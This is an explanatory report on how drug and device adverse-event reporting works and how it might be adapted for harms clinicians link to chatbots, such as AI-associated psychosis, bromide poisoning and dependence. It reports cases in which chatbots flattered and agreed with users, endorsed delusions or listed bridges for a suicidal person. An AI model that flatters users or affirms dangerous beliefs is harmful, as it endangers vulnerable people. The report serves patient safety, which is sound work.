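# Adverse event reporting by clinicians for harms linked to conversational AI

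## How drug and device harms are reported, and where chatbots stand

In adverse event reporting, clinicians, patients and companies tell a regulator about harm they suspect a medical product caused. An adverse event is any harmful occurrence during or after use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. Most countries run reporting systems for medicines, vaccines and medical devices, and regulators rely on them to catch dangers that were unknown when a product went on sale. There is no equivalent for conversational AI (software, usually called a chatbot, that uses a large language model to answer in natural language). Doctors and therapists now treat patients whose delusions, suicidal crises or poisonings they link to a chatbot, but they have no standing channel for reporting these cases.

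### Why trials miss harms, and what thalidomide changed

Before a regulator approves a drug, the maker tests it in clinical trials, usually on a few thousand people at most. That is enough to show whether the drug works and to find its common side effects, but too few to find the rare ones. If a drug seriously harms a fraction *p* of the people who take it, the chance that a trial of *n* people has no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. So a trial of 3,000 people without a single case of liver failure is still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate of 1 in 1,000. For a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000, a company would have to enrol about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and a single case would probably be attributed to chance.

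Most trials also end within weeks or months, so they miss a cancer that takes ten years to appear. The volunteers differ from the patients who are treated later. Investigators commonly exclude pregnant women, people with several illnesses and, in psychiatric trials, people at high risk of suicide.

Thalidomide led governments to act on the reporting of drug harms. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. By the usual estimate, it damaged the limbs and organs of more than 10,000 babies. Two doctors separately linked the drug to these injuries. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, warned the company in November 1961, and it withdrew the drug in West Germany within two weeks. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, described his cases in a short letter to *The Lancet* that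 December and asked whether other readers had seen the same thing.

Spontaneous reporting is more or less a permanent version of McBride's question. A regulator collects reports from people who suspect harm, instead of counting cases in a defined population. Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963, and the next year the committee gave doctors a yellow reply-paid card for reporting any suspected reaction. The Yellow Card scheme still runs, now mostly online, and patients can use it too. A suspicion is enough to file a report. Proof usually comes from other doctors' cases, so a doctor who waited for it would report years late or never.

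Thalidomide's harms were relatively easy to notice because the limb defects were so rare and striking that even a handful in one clinic was unusual. Psychosis and suicidal crises are common without any chatbot involved, so a psychiatrist who sees three cases in a month has no particular reason to suspect a new cause.

### One drug report from start to finish

Suppose a psychiatrist in the United States starts a patient on a newly approved antidepressant, and five weeks later the patient is in hospital with jaundice and a failing liver. The psychiatrist suspects the drug. No federal rule requires individual doctors to report such a case, but the psychiatrist can do so online in one sitting, using Form 3500 from the MedWatch programme of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and devices. The form has space for the patient's age and sex, what happened and the outcome,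 the suspected drug with its dose and dates, and the other medicines the patient was taking.

The psychiatrist could also call the manufacturer, which has stricter reporting rules. The company must notify the regulator within 15 calendar days of learning of a reaction that is both serious (a regulatory term for outcomes such as death or hospital admission) and missing from the drug's label. Either way, the case becomes an individual case safety report, the standard record of one patient's suspected harm from a product. Since October 1, 2026, the FDA has required companies that send these reports through its electronic gateway to use one data format, E2B(R3). Companies without compatible software can enter the case in a web form.

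Coders then translate the reporter's words into terms from a shared medical dictionary, MedDRA, so that one doctor's "icterus" and another's "jaundiced" are filed under the same term. A reviewer can find similar cases only if they are coded the same way.

FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* describes what happens next. Staff in the agency's centres for drugs and for biologics (products made from living material, such as vaccines) regularly examine the database. When they notice a possible new risk, they log it as a potential signal, meaning information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to investigate. The agency publishes a list of these signals every quarter. In 2007 Congress required the agency to publish the list and to screen the database every two weeks. In 2016 it dropped the two-week interval and told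 the agency to publish its criteria for posting signals.

A listing means that the FDA is evaluating the matter and has reached no conclusion. The agency may clear the drug. Otherwise, it can require a new warning on the label, ask for more data, or impose a "risk evaluation and mitigation strategy", a set of extra conditions on use such as compulsory blood tests. Its strongest options are to suspend sales of the drug or withdraw it from the market.

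The FDA acknowledges that a single report is weak evidence. It is unverified, it may be a duplicate, and an illness or another drug may have caused the reaction. The reports also can't show how often a reaction occurs, because that requires knowing how many people were exposed and estimating how many cases doctors never reported. They can still prompt a regulator to investigate.

### How device reporting differs

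If an implanted nerve stimulator had harmed the psychiatrist's patient, the report would most likely have reached the regulator through the manufacturer. FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* describes the federal reporting rules for manufacturers, importers and health facilities. A manufacturer must report once it has information reasonably suggesting that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. A hospital, nursing home or outpatient treatment centre must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it does not know who made the device. A doctor's private office does not count as a facility, so a psychiatrist working alone reports voluntarily here too. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, manufacturers file more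 than 95% of device reports. They have 30 days to report after learning of an event, or 5 working days for certain high-risk events.

Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. For example, they must report an infusion pump that doubles the dose while a nurse is testing it. This may be the most useful rule from either system to apply to chatbots, since a chatbot can give potentially lethal advice to someone who happens to ignore it.

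FDA's *MDR Data Files* states that the agency receives over two million medical device reports a year, though one event produces four records if a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a voluntary reporter all report it. The records have fields for the model number, the lot number and whether the device went back to its manufacturer for examination, which can reveal a fault such as a broken valve in a pump.

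Relying on manufacturers to report harms can leave the record incomplete. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study in *The BMJ* of summary reports, which let a company bundle many events into one filing. The FDA said in 2019 that it had ended its main programme of this kind, but it kept granting exemptions that it never made public. Of the summary reports in the study, 57% described an event with no identified problem in the device or its use. Another 11% wrongly gave the number of events as one, which hid nearly 12,000 events from the count. These figures show what companies submitted when the regulator let them report less, and ordinary device reports may well be better. But a chatbot reporting system built on the device model would depend on companies in the same way.

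### The US system in 2026

Until March 2026, the FDA divided about 6 million reports a year among seven databases. On March 11, it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform meant to replace them all.

| Older system | Reports it held | Move into AEMS |
|---|---|---|
| FAERS | Drugs, biologics, cosmetics, colour additives | At launch |
| VAERS | Vaccines (run jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention) | Data displayed in AEMS from launch |
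| AERS (two databases) | Animal drugs; animal foods | At launch |
| MAUDE | Medical devices | Planned for May 2026, then July 27 |
| HFCS | Human foods, dietary supplements | Planned for May 2026 |
| CTPAE | E-cigarettes and other tobacco products | Planned for May 2026 |

The move of device reports to the new database was delayed, and it is unclear whether it has happened. *eMDR System Enhancements*, FDA's schedule for changes to electronic device reporting, set the move for July 27, 2026, after an outage beginning on July 22, but still listed it as upcoming in late September. *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026), dated August 18, still drew on MAUDE and described it as updated monthly. This is weak evidence either way, since an old public database can stay online after new reports start going elsewhere. Anyone searching for device reports at the end of 2026 should probably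 try both databases.

AEMS mainly gives the public faster and more convenient access to reports. Drug reports now appear in close to real time instead of quarterly, but reporting duties stay the same. *Adverse Events Centralized*, a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, found no change in what companies must submit, apart from some codes in device reports. The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* describes the vaccine reporting website and its requirements as unchanged. According to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, the agency has not explained how it will judge the credibility of reports that it publishes as they come in. A public database of chatbot harms would face the same problem from the start, amid existing lawsuits and press attention.

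### What a chatbot is, for the purposes of a report

Drug reporting relies on the suspected product staying the same. One 20 mg tablet is much like the next, so the name, dose and batch number on the box identify almost exactly what the patient swallowed. A chatbot's name identifies what the patient used much less precisely.

A chatbot app such as ChatGPT runs on a model, the trained network that produces the text. A developer usually offers several models at once and replaces them every few months, and some apps choose between models automatically, depending on the question. A patient who reports using ChatGPT in March may therefore have used several models.

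The developer can also change a model and keep its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. The company reversed the update within days. Someone who used ChatGPT before and after the update talked to two versions that behaved quite differently under the same name, and nothing in the conversation marked the change.

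The company that runs a chatbot, often called the operator, may be paying to use a model that another company trained. The operator writes a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally cannot see. The same model can act as a homework tutor under one system prompt and as a girlfriend under another. If a companion app harms someone, the cause may be the model, the operator's instructions or their combination, and the patient may not know which company's model the app used.

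Memory also makes a chatbot's answers harder to reproduce. A model by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next, but many apps save notes about the user, or search the user's old conversations, and insert the relevant text into the new one. A belief that a patient shared months earlier can therefore affect a new answer, and a clinician who types the patient's question into a fresh account is testing the chatbot without that context. Even within a single conversation, the model uses the whole exchange so far to produce each reply, so a reply late in a long conversation may differ greatly from the first.

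Finally, the same question can get a safe answer once and a dangerous one minutes later. A model builds its reply from small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. If 1% of the replies to a question are harmful, an investigator who asks it 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no harmful reply. Small drug trials can miss rare harms for the same reason. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) lists this variation, and performance that can change over time, among the ways generative AI differs from conventional medical software.

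With a chatbot, there is no physical device to examine, as there is with an infusion pump. The closest substitute would be the transcript together with the developer's records of which model, version, instructions and stored memories produced it, but a clinician has at most the transcript.

### Where a report about a chatbot would go

The same psychiatrist might see another patient, who has started no new drug but has spent five weeks talking to a general-purpose chatbot and arrives convinced that it has revealed a secret mission to him. Some clinicians call this AI-associated psychosis, meaning psychosis linked in time and content to chatbot use. The term does not assert that the chatbot caused it. Suspecting the chatbot may be as reasonable as suspecting the antidepressant was, but the psychiatrist has no established form for reporting it and no established recipient. The FDA's drug records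 now have a code for data drawn from a digital platform, but it identifies the platform as the place where someone learned of a drug's harm, not as the suspected cause.

In April 2026 the computer scientist Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, looked for data on real-world harm and found no reporting requirement for chatbots like the one for medicines and devices. The legal duty for medicines falls mainly on companies, so the contrast is a little smaller for doctors. Some volunteers now collect reports. The Human Line Project gathers stories from the public and the press, and the AI Incident Database is larger but less carefully edited. Both depend on people having heard of them, and most people have not. Doctors can also publish case reports in journals. These tend to be more accurate but are published one patient at a time.

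The best figures Reiter found came from a Danish study by Olsen and colleagues, who searched psychiatric notes written between September 2022 and June 2025. They found 38 patients, fewer than 0.1% of those in the service, whose chatbot use had done harm, for instance by reinforcing a delusion or worsening a mania. Unlike the volunteer lists, this study has a denominator, but the search could only find what clinicians had written down, and for much of that period few would have thought to ask about chatbots. The true figure is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

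In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19 on questions including how to monitor these devices once they are in use. The paper proposes no policy and covers only medical devices. Whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for.

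That leaves the psychiatrist with the company's own feedback form. Reiter points out that vendors keep what users send there and treat it as sensitive commercial data.

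## What counts as an adverse event from a chatbot

A reporting form for chatbot harms would first have to specify which cases clinicians should report. Drug and device regulators already have terms for reportable cases, but several sound interchangeable, so this section applies them all to one invented example. A man with toothache asks a chatbot how much paracetamol he can take in a day, and it gives him a figure twice the limit on the packet.

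### From an unsafe reply to a serious event

An unsafe output is text that could plausibly lead to harm if someone acted on it. The text counts as unsafe even if the user ignores it or is a researcher posing as a patient. The term comes from AI testing. The closest thing in medical device law is a wrong result from a diagnostic test.

An adverse event may or may not also be a malfunction, which under the US device rules is a failure to perform as intended. Identifying a malfunction therefore requires a record of what was intended. The maker of a dose calculator will have one. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot may have published principles for its behaviour, but probably nothing as exact as a specification for paracetamol doses. A companion app designed to be agreeable could even endorse a user's dangerous plan while working as intended.

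Suppose the man is about to swallow the tablets when his wife reads him the packet. This is a near miss, because a real person was in danger and escaped harm through luck or someone's intervention. If he then writes to the company about the wrong figure, he has made a complaint, which is an allegation that the product is deficient. A complaint may describe anything from a spelling mistake to a death. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) tells companies to evaluate each complaint to see whether it describes something they must report.

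Suppose a man takes some tablets after consulting a chatbot and vomits that night. The vomiting is an adverse event because it followed his use of the chatbot, and it would still be one if he had caught a stomach bug from his son. It becomes an adverse reaction once someone suspects that the chatbot contributed. Drug regulators generally treat a doctor's spontaneous report as a suspected reaction, since a doctor with no suspicion would have little reason to send it. If the man's liver fails and a hospital admits him, the event is also serious.

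The word "reaction" doesn't quite fit chatbots, because the paracetamol damaged the liver and the chatbot only gave a dosage figure. British device law deals with this by covering incidents that lead to harm "directly or indirectly".

### Serious is not the same as severe

Severity is how intense a symptom is, while seriousness depends on the outcome. A severe headache that passes by itself is not serious, but a fairly mild psychotic episode is serious under the drug rules if it puts the patient in hospital overnight. Serious incidents have reporting deadlines. British device makers normally have at most 15 days to report one, 10 if someone has died or deteriorated unexpectedly, and 2 if the incident threatens public health.

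The criteria for an adverse event differ between reporting systems. For drugs, the current international text is EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the European Union on March 18, 2026. For medical devices in Great Britain, the current text is *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024*.

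| Outcome | Drugs (international) | Devices (Britain) | Devices (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Danger to life | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital admission or a longer stay | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Lasting disability or impairment | Yes | Yes, if permanent | Yes, if permanent |
| Treatment needed to prevent permanent impairment | Can count as medically important | Yes | Yes |
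| Chronic disease | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Birth defect | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Other medically important event | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

The third row matters most for psychiatry. A patient who spends a week on a ward with delusions and recovers fully has had a serious event under the drug rules and the British device rules, but the admission alone would not qualify under the US device rules. A chatbot scheme that used the US device wording could therefore miss many of the cases that have alarmed psychiatrists.

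Hospital admission is also an uneven measure of psychiatric harm. Whether a suicidal patient is admitted depends on local law and on how many beds are free, so the same condition can count as serious in one patient and not in another. *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, a consensus study by Taher, Bhanushali and colleagues (2024), found 94% agreement that the usual definition of a serious adverse event does not suit mental health interventions. Researchers also confuse "serious" with "severe". *The impact of mobile health interventions on patients with schizophrenia*, a meta-analysis of phone-based programmes, graded events by "severity" using the categories "serious" and "non-serious".

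### The UK regulator's examples

British device law starts from the "incident", which can be a malfunction, a side-effect, a design that prevents safe use, inadequate instructions or a wrong diagnostic result. An incident is serious if it led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in anyone's health or a serious public health threat. Near misses therefore count. One official example, in MHRA's *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024*, is a urinary catheter that someone used after its lubricating coating had dried. The potential for serious injury makes it reportable. (The MHRA, or Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, regulates drugs and devices in the UK.)

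In 2025 the agency added mental health products to its examples for software makers, after a working group in April that included clinicians, researchers and people with experience of mental illness. MHRA's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents involving software* lists these among the incidents that may be reportable:

- An AI chatbot "hallucinates" (makes things up) and gives a user unhelpful, inaccurate or inadequate advice.
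- A mental health tool fails to alert a professional when a user's condition reaches a preset threshold.
- A triage tool suggests light-touch talking therapy for anxiety and misses severe symptoms, because an error kept it from asking about trauma.
- Caseload software ranks patients at high risk of relapse as low risk, so nobody reviews them first.
- A filter on a peer-support site misses harmful posts in which users have swapped letters for symbols.
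- A virtual reality headset fails to show the clinical content and keeps the user in a distressing scene.

The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (August 2025) warns that therapy chatbots might enable suicidal thoughts or delusions, harms closer to the cases that worry psychiatrists.

The chatbot example in the list looks very broad, since chatbots often give unhelpful advice. Such advice is reportable only if it also meets the test for a serious incident. But the phrase "might lead to" in that test is much looser for a chatbot than for a catheter, because a dried-out catheter can injure people in a few known ways, while almost any wrong answer about health might kill somebody. The examples also bind only the makers of medical devices, so they don't cover most of the chatbots that patients use.

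### Six hard cases

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) published a case of new-onset psychosis associated with chatbot use. In a case like this, the psychosis is the adverse event, and a reply that agreed with the delusion is an unsafe output. A form should record them separately because either can occur without the other. Someone may become psychotic while the chatbot keeps disagreeing with them. A chatbot may also endorse a delusion that a patient has held unchanged for ten years, which is an unsafe output but not a new event. If the patient then stops taking medication and relapses, the relapse is the event.

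Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) cautions that media reports of such cases may leave out a family history of schizophrenia, and that the people involved have often been staying up all night and avoiding others. Those facts help in assessing whether the chatbot contributed, but that assessment comes after the report. A clinician can still report a case with this kind of history, because a suspicion is enough.

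*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with bromide poisoning and no psychiatric history. He came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and doctors put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Bromide was once a common sedative, and too much of it can cause psychosis.

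The man could not explain what he had done until he improved. He had read about the harms of table salt and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced salt with sodium bromide bought online, which he used for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still stable without antipsychotic medication two weeks after discharge.

This was a serious adverse event, and the doctors suspected that ChatGPT had played a part. They couldn't tell whether its output was unsafe because they never had access to the man's conversation. He had read that bromide can replace chloride, but the doctors thought this was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. So the man may have misapplied a correct answer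 about cleaning.

That would not exclude the case under device rules. FDA includes user error among the ways a device can contribute to an injury, because such errors often reflect problems with design or labelling. A disclaimer would not rule the case out either. Asked about it, OpenAI pointed to terms stating that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. But the British list of reportable incidents includes a missed diagnosis by a triage tool that someone used against its disclaimer. A form that required a transcript, or proof of a bad reply, would have excluded this case, which is one of the best-documented chatbot harms.

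In *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), Frances and Ramos describe a chatbot that listed nearby bridges for someone who had just expressed suicidal thoughts. Their catalogue includes both events from daily life and stress tests, and it is unclear which this was. The classification depends on which it was. If the person was a tester, nobody was in danger and the reply was only an unsafe output. If the person was suicidal and avoided harm only because a friend happened to phone, it was a near miss.

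A psychiatrist whose patient shows her such a conversation the next morning should be able to report it. She should also be able to report less dramatic failures. HopeBot, a chatbot that screens people for depression, responded to simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care. With a real patient, that too could have been a near miss.

Dependence on a chatbot can grow without any single bad reply. A woman talks to a companion app for months, first for an hour in the evening and eventually for most of the night. She stops seeing friends and then loses her job. Every message she received might pass a safety review, and there is no malfunction or obvious date for the event. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites a study in which 17% of adolescents showed signs of relying on AI companions at the start,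 meaning that they habitually used them in place of human company, and 24% did at follow-up.

The drug rules handle this case better than the device rules. Since 1994, international drug guidance has listed the development of drug dependency as an example of a medically important event, so it can count as serious without a hospital admission. Britain's category of "side-effect" might also cover it, since that category doesn't require a fault in the product. Clinicians could date the event from its first clear consequence, such as the lost job, and record how long the heavy use had lasted. Harm that builds up over a long conversation is also hard to test for, since most safety tests use short exchanges.

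A man believes that ChatGPT controls his thoughts, but he has never used it. His delusion is by definition not an adverse event, because he did not use the product. People with psychosis have long had delusions about the technology of their day, including radio and television, and reporting such cases would inflate the count of adverse events. The clinician has to ask whether the patient has used AI. A patient who says no may still have read AI-written answers, which some search engines now place above their results.

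Chatbots can also harm people who never use them, for instance if a deluded user attacks a relative. Drug reports focus on the patient who took the drug. The British device rules are the better model here because they cover the death or serious deterioration of "any person".

Delayed care can be an adverse event, for example when a chatbot tells a woman that her stomach pain is probably indigestion and she reaches hospital two days later with a burst appendix. The MHRA treats this kind of indirect harm as the most likely result of serious incidents with medical software, and its examples include symptom checkers that give false reassurance. *A WeChat-based, expert knowledge-constrained artificial intelligence health education intervention*, a trial of an AI health education tool for surgical patients, counts delayed medical consultation as an adverse event and allows investigators to classify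 the delay as serious if substantial clinical harm follows.

The adverse event in this case is the burst appendix, and the chatbot's reassurance may have contributed to it. A delay that made no difference to the illness would be closer to a near miss. Reports of this kind will probably be rare even if the harm is common, because a surgeon has little reason to ask a patient with appendicitis about chatbots.

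### The "Digital Adverse Events" taxonomy

The preprint *Digital Adverse Events* proposes one category for the psychological harms in these cases. A digital adverse event is an unintended negative outcome that follows or accompanies interaction with a digital system, particularly conversational AI. The outcome may be cognitive, emotional, behavioural, relational or psychopathological. The preprint sorts these events along five axes, which the patient convinced of a secret mission can illustrate:

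| Axis | What it records | The patient with the secret mission |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenological domain | What kind of trouble the person is in | Psychosis |
| Presumed mechanism | How the interaction may have done harm | The chatbot kept agreeing with him |
| Severity | How bad it is | Severe |
| User vulnerability | What put this person at risk | Lost sleep, an earlier episode of mania |
| System-level features | What about the product may matter | Memory across conversations |

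The preprint rejects the label "AI-induced psychosis" because "induced" asserts a cause that the evidence does not yet support, and because "psychosis" is too narrow. It leaves out emotional dependence, social withdrawal, excessive trust in the chatbot's answers and harmful ways of treating it as a person. The first objection seems right, and "AI-associated psychosis" largely addresses it. The second matters more for a reporting form. If the form asked only about psychosis, clinicians would not report the case of the woman who lost her job.

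As a reporting standard, the scheme has gaps. It grades severity but doesn't separately grade seriousness, which sets priorities in drug and device reporting. It also has reporters give a "presumed mechanism" when the least is known, so a form should probably make that field optional. The definition covers only psychological and social outcomes, so it would include the bromide patient's hallucinations but strictly not his poisoning, and it would exclude the burst appendix. The preprint describes its categories as preliminary.

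### What researchers have counted

Clinical trials ought to be the easiest place to define an adverse event, because researchers choose the definition in advance and follow a known group of people. Most trials of digital mental health products have not reported adverse events at all. The MHRA's August 2025 report cites a review by Gómez Bergin and colleagues from 2023, in which 26% of trials, or 6 out of 23, gave adverse events in their main results paper. Later reviews found much the same:

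- In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024), 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps reported adverse events.
- In *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, a review of products for young people, 32.4% of studies described how they assessed adverse events and 21.6% reported any as outcomes.

The research on generative chatbots is even less settled. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of chatbots built for mental health. None defined an adverse event, and only two formally monitored for them. Those two mostly recorded what the chatbot wrote. The Woebot trial listed four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover. The Therabot trial recorded 13 times when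 staff had to correct inappropriate medical advice from the chatbot. In this report's terms, these are unsafe outputs, and some may have been near misses.

Other trials count different things. The protocol for a British trial with female veterans, *Cognitive–behavioural therapy smartphone app for low mood and worry management*, relies on a standard depression questionnaire, counting an adverse event when a participant reports suicidal thoughts on more than half the days or her overall score worsens to "severe". *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* asked participants to report any health problem, whether or not they thought the app was involved, and its list ranged from infections to family conflicts.

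These numbers cannot be added or compared. A chatbot could score zero on the questionnaire measure and 13 on the measure of bad replies, or the other way round. In *Identifying, Monitoring, and Reporting Adverse Events in Digital Mental Health*, Gomez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues (2026) used a workshop with 13 people and a consultation with 12 to draw up guidance for British trials. The guidance may help, but *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* (2026) found that the field still had no agreed framework.

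### How wide to set the threshold

The definition of an adverse event can greatly change how many are counted. Steenstra and Bickmore (2025), in *A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents*, cite estimates that between 3% and more than 50% of psychotherapy patients have unwanted effects, depending on what researchers counted and how. The psychologists they interviewed also said that good therapy can be painful. Someone who feels worse after a chatbot refuses to agree that his family is plotting against him has not necessarily been harmed.

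The trial in which participants were asked about every health problem shows roughly what the widest possible threshold would collect. Its 322 app users reported 190 events. None was serious, and only one report criticized the app, for not relieving the person's work stress. About 37% of the app group reported at least one event, against 38% of the control group, so nearly all of these events were part of ordinary life. At that rate, a chatbot with 10 million users would have 3.7 million with an event to report, and reviewers would have little chance of finding the few cases that mattered.

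A narrow threshold, such as deaths and hospital admissions only, would keep the number of reports manageable for reviewers, but it would exclude every near miss and would not capture dependence until someone was in hospital. Also requiring a faulty reply from the chatbot would exclude the bromide case. The best argument for leaving the list of chatbot harms open is that nobody drawing one up in 2022 would have thought to include bromide poisoning.

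The two thresholds conflict less than they seem to, because the trial received so many reports by asking for every event, whether or not the chatbot was suspected of causing it. A clinicians' form would ask only for suspected harm, which would exclude most infections and family quarrels. It could accept harm of any kind, along with near misses in which a real patient could have died or been seriously harmed. Unsafe outputs from tests, where no patient was involved, could go to the developer.

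Reviewers would read serious cases and near misses individually, and would only count the rest and watch for a rise. British device makers already do roughly this, since they must report a significant increase even in events that are not normally reportable. The approach is weakest for slow harms such as dependence, because counts mean little unless clinicians agree on when heavy use becomes dependence, and neither of the main diagnostic manuals defines that for chatbots.

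## Judging whether the chatbot contributed

When a regulator or manufacturer receives a report of a suspected drug reaction, its staff usually try to judge how likely it is that the drug contributed. This is called causality assessment, and it is difficult because most drug reactions look like ordinary illness. Liver failure caused by an antidepressant, for example, can look much like liver failure caused by hepatitis. Assessors mainly use a set of categories from the World Health Organization (WHO) and a questionnaire called the Naranjo scale. Pharmacologists designed both for medicines, so assessors would need to replace some of the criteria before applying them to a conversation.

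### The WHO categories

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, the WHO's centre for monitoring drug safety, defines six categories of causality in *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment*. The categories depend partly on what happens to the symptoms when the patient stops using the product (dechallenge) and when the patient uses it again (rechallenge).

| Category | Timing | Other explanations | After stopping |
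|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Disease and other drugs cannot explain the event | Response fits what the drug is known to do |
| Probable | Reasonable | Disease and other drugs are unlikely explanations | Response is clinically reasonable |
| Possible | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs could also explain it | Information may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Disease or other drugs explain it plausibly | Not a criterion |
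| Conditional | More data needed, or under examination | | |
| Unassessable | Information too thin or contradictory, and nobody can supply more | | |

Assessors rate most reports "possible" or "probable", so they normally start with one of those ratings and move up or down if the case doesn't fit.

To be rated "certain", a case also needs a satisfactory rechallenge, unless the evidence is already convincing without it. The event must also be a specific disorder or a recognised drug effect, such as a violent allergic reaction straight after a dose of a drug the patient has had before. An event that is neither can never be "certain", even if it returns on rechallenge. Delusions have many causes and no feature that identifies a chatbot as the source, so "probable" is almost certainly the highest category a case of AI-associated psychosis could reach.

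The centre says the method can reduce disagreement between assessors, but cannot prove that a drug caused an event or measure how much the drug contributed.

### The Naranjo scale

The Naranjo scale replaces the overall judgement with ten questions. Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, first had two physicians and four pharmacists sort 63 published cases into definite, probable, possible and doubtful. Any two of them agreed on only about half the cases. Six weeks later, the six scored the same cases with the questionnaire, and agreement between pairs rose to 83–92%.

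The total runs from −4 to +13. A score of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". An answer of "do not know" always scores 0. The last column below lists untested replacements that an assessor could use for a chatbot.

| Question | Yes | No | What it assumes about a drug | Possible replacement for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there conclusive earlier reports? | +1 | 0 | Its effects stay the same from year to year | Detailed cases involving the same or a similar model |
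| 2. Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | Exposure has a clear start | Date when heavy use began, against the first sign of the belief |
| 3. Did it improve after stopping, or with a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | Its effect wears off | Improvement after stopping use, with nothing else changed |
| 4. Did it return on re-exposure? | +2 | −1 | The second dose matches the first | Return on resuming the same model, with the same memory and settings |
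| 5. Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | An assessor can exclude other causes | The same question, with sleep loss and bereavement included |
| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | A convincing dummy exists | None for a single patient |
| 7. Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | The body keeps a trace of the exposure | A transcript in which the chatbot endorsed the belief or gave dangerous advice |
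| 8. Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | Dose is measurable | Hours or messages a day, from account records |
| 9. Has the patient reacted this way before to this or a similar drug? | +1 | 0 | Related drugs share effects | An earlier episode while using any chatbot |
| 10. Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 | 0 | A test or a visible sign can confirm it | A clinician's own observations |

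Of these replacements, the transcript in place of the blood level is probably the most useful. A toxic level shows that a harmful amount of the drug reached the patient, and a transcript can show that a harmful reply did. The blood level of the man with bromide poisoning confirmed that bromide had made him ill, but only the missing conversation could have shown whether ChatGPT had led him to take it. When harm comes through something the patient did, an assessor should judge separately whether the chatbot led to the action and whether the action caused the harm.

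Dose is harder to replace. Account records could show that a man sent 40 messages a day in March and 600 in May, but 600 short messages about football are hardly a larger dose than 40 about his belief that he is on a secret mission. Published accounts rarely give even message counts. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a synthesis of published cases, notes that in one of its entries on prolonged chatbot use, nobody had systematically quantified the exposure. The 1981 study also defined a drug reaction as one that follows a normal medical dose, which excluded poisoning and drug abuse. A chatbot has no normal dose, and the cases that worry psychiatrists often involve whole nights of use.

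Question 4 depends on the product staying the same. A patient who returns to the same app after three months may get a different model, and if the symptoms don't recur, that is only weak evidence about whether the old model contributed.

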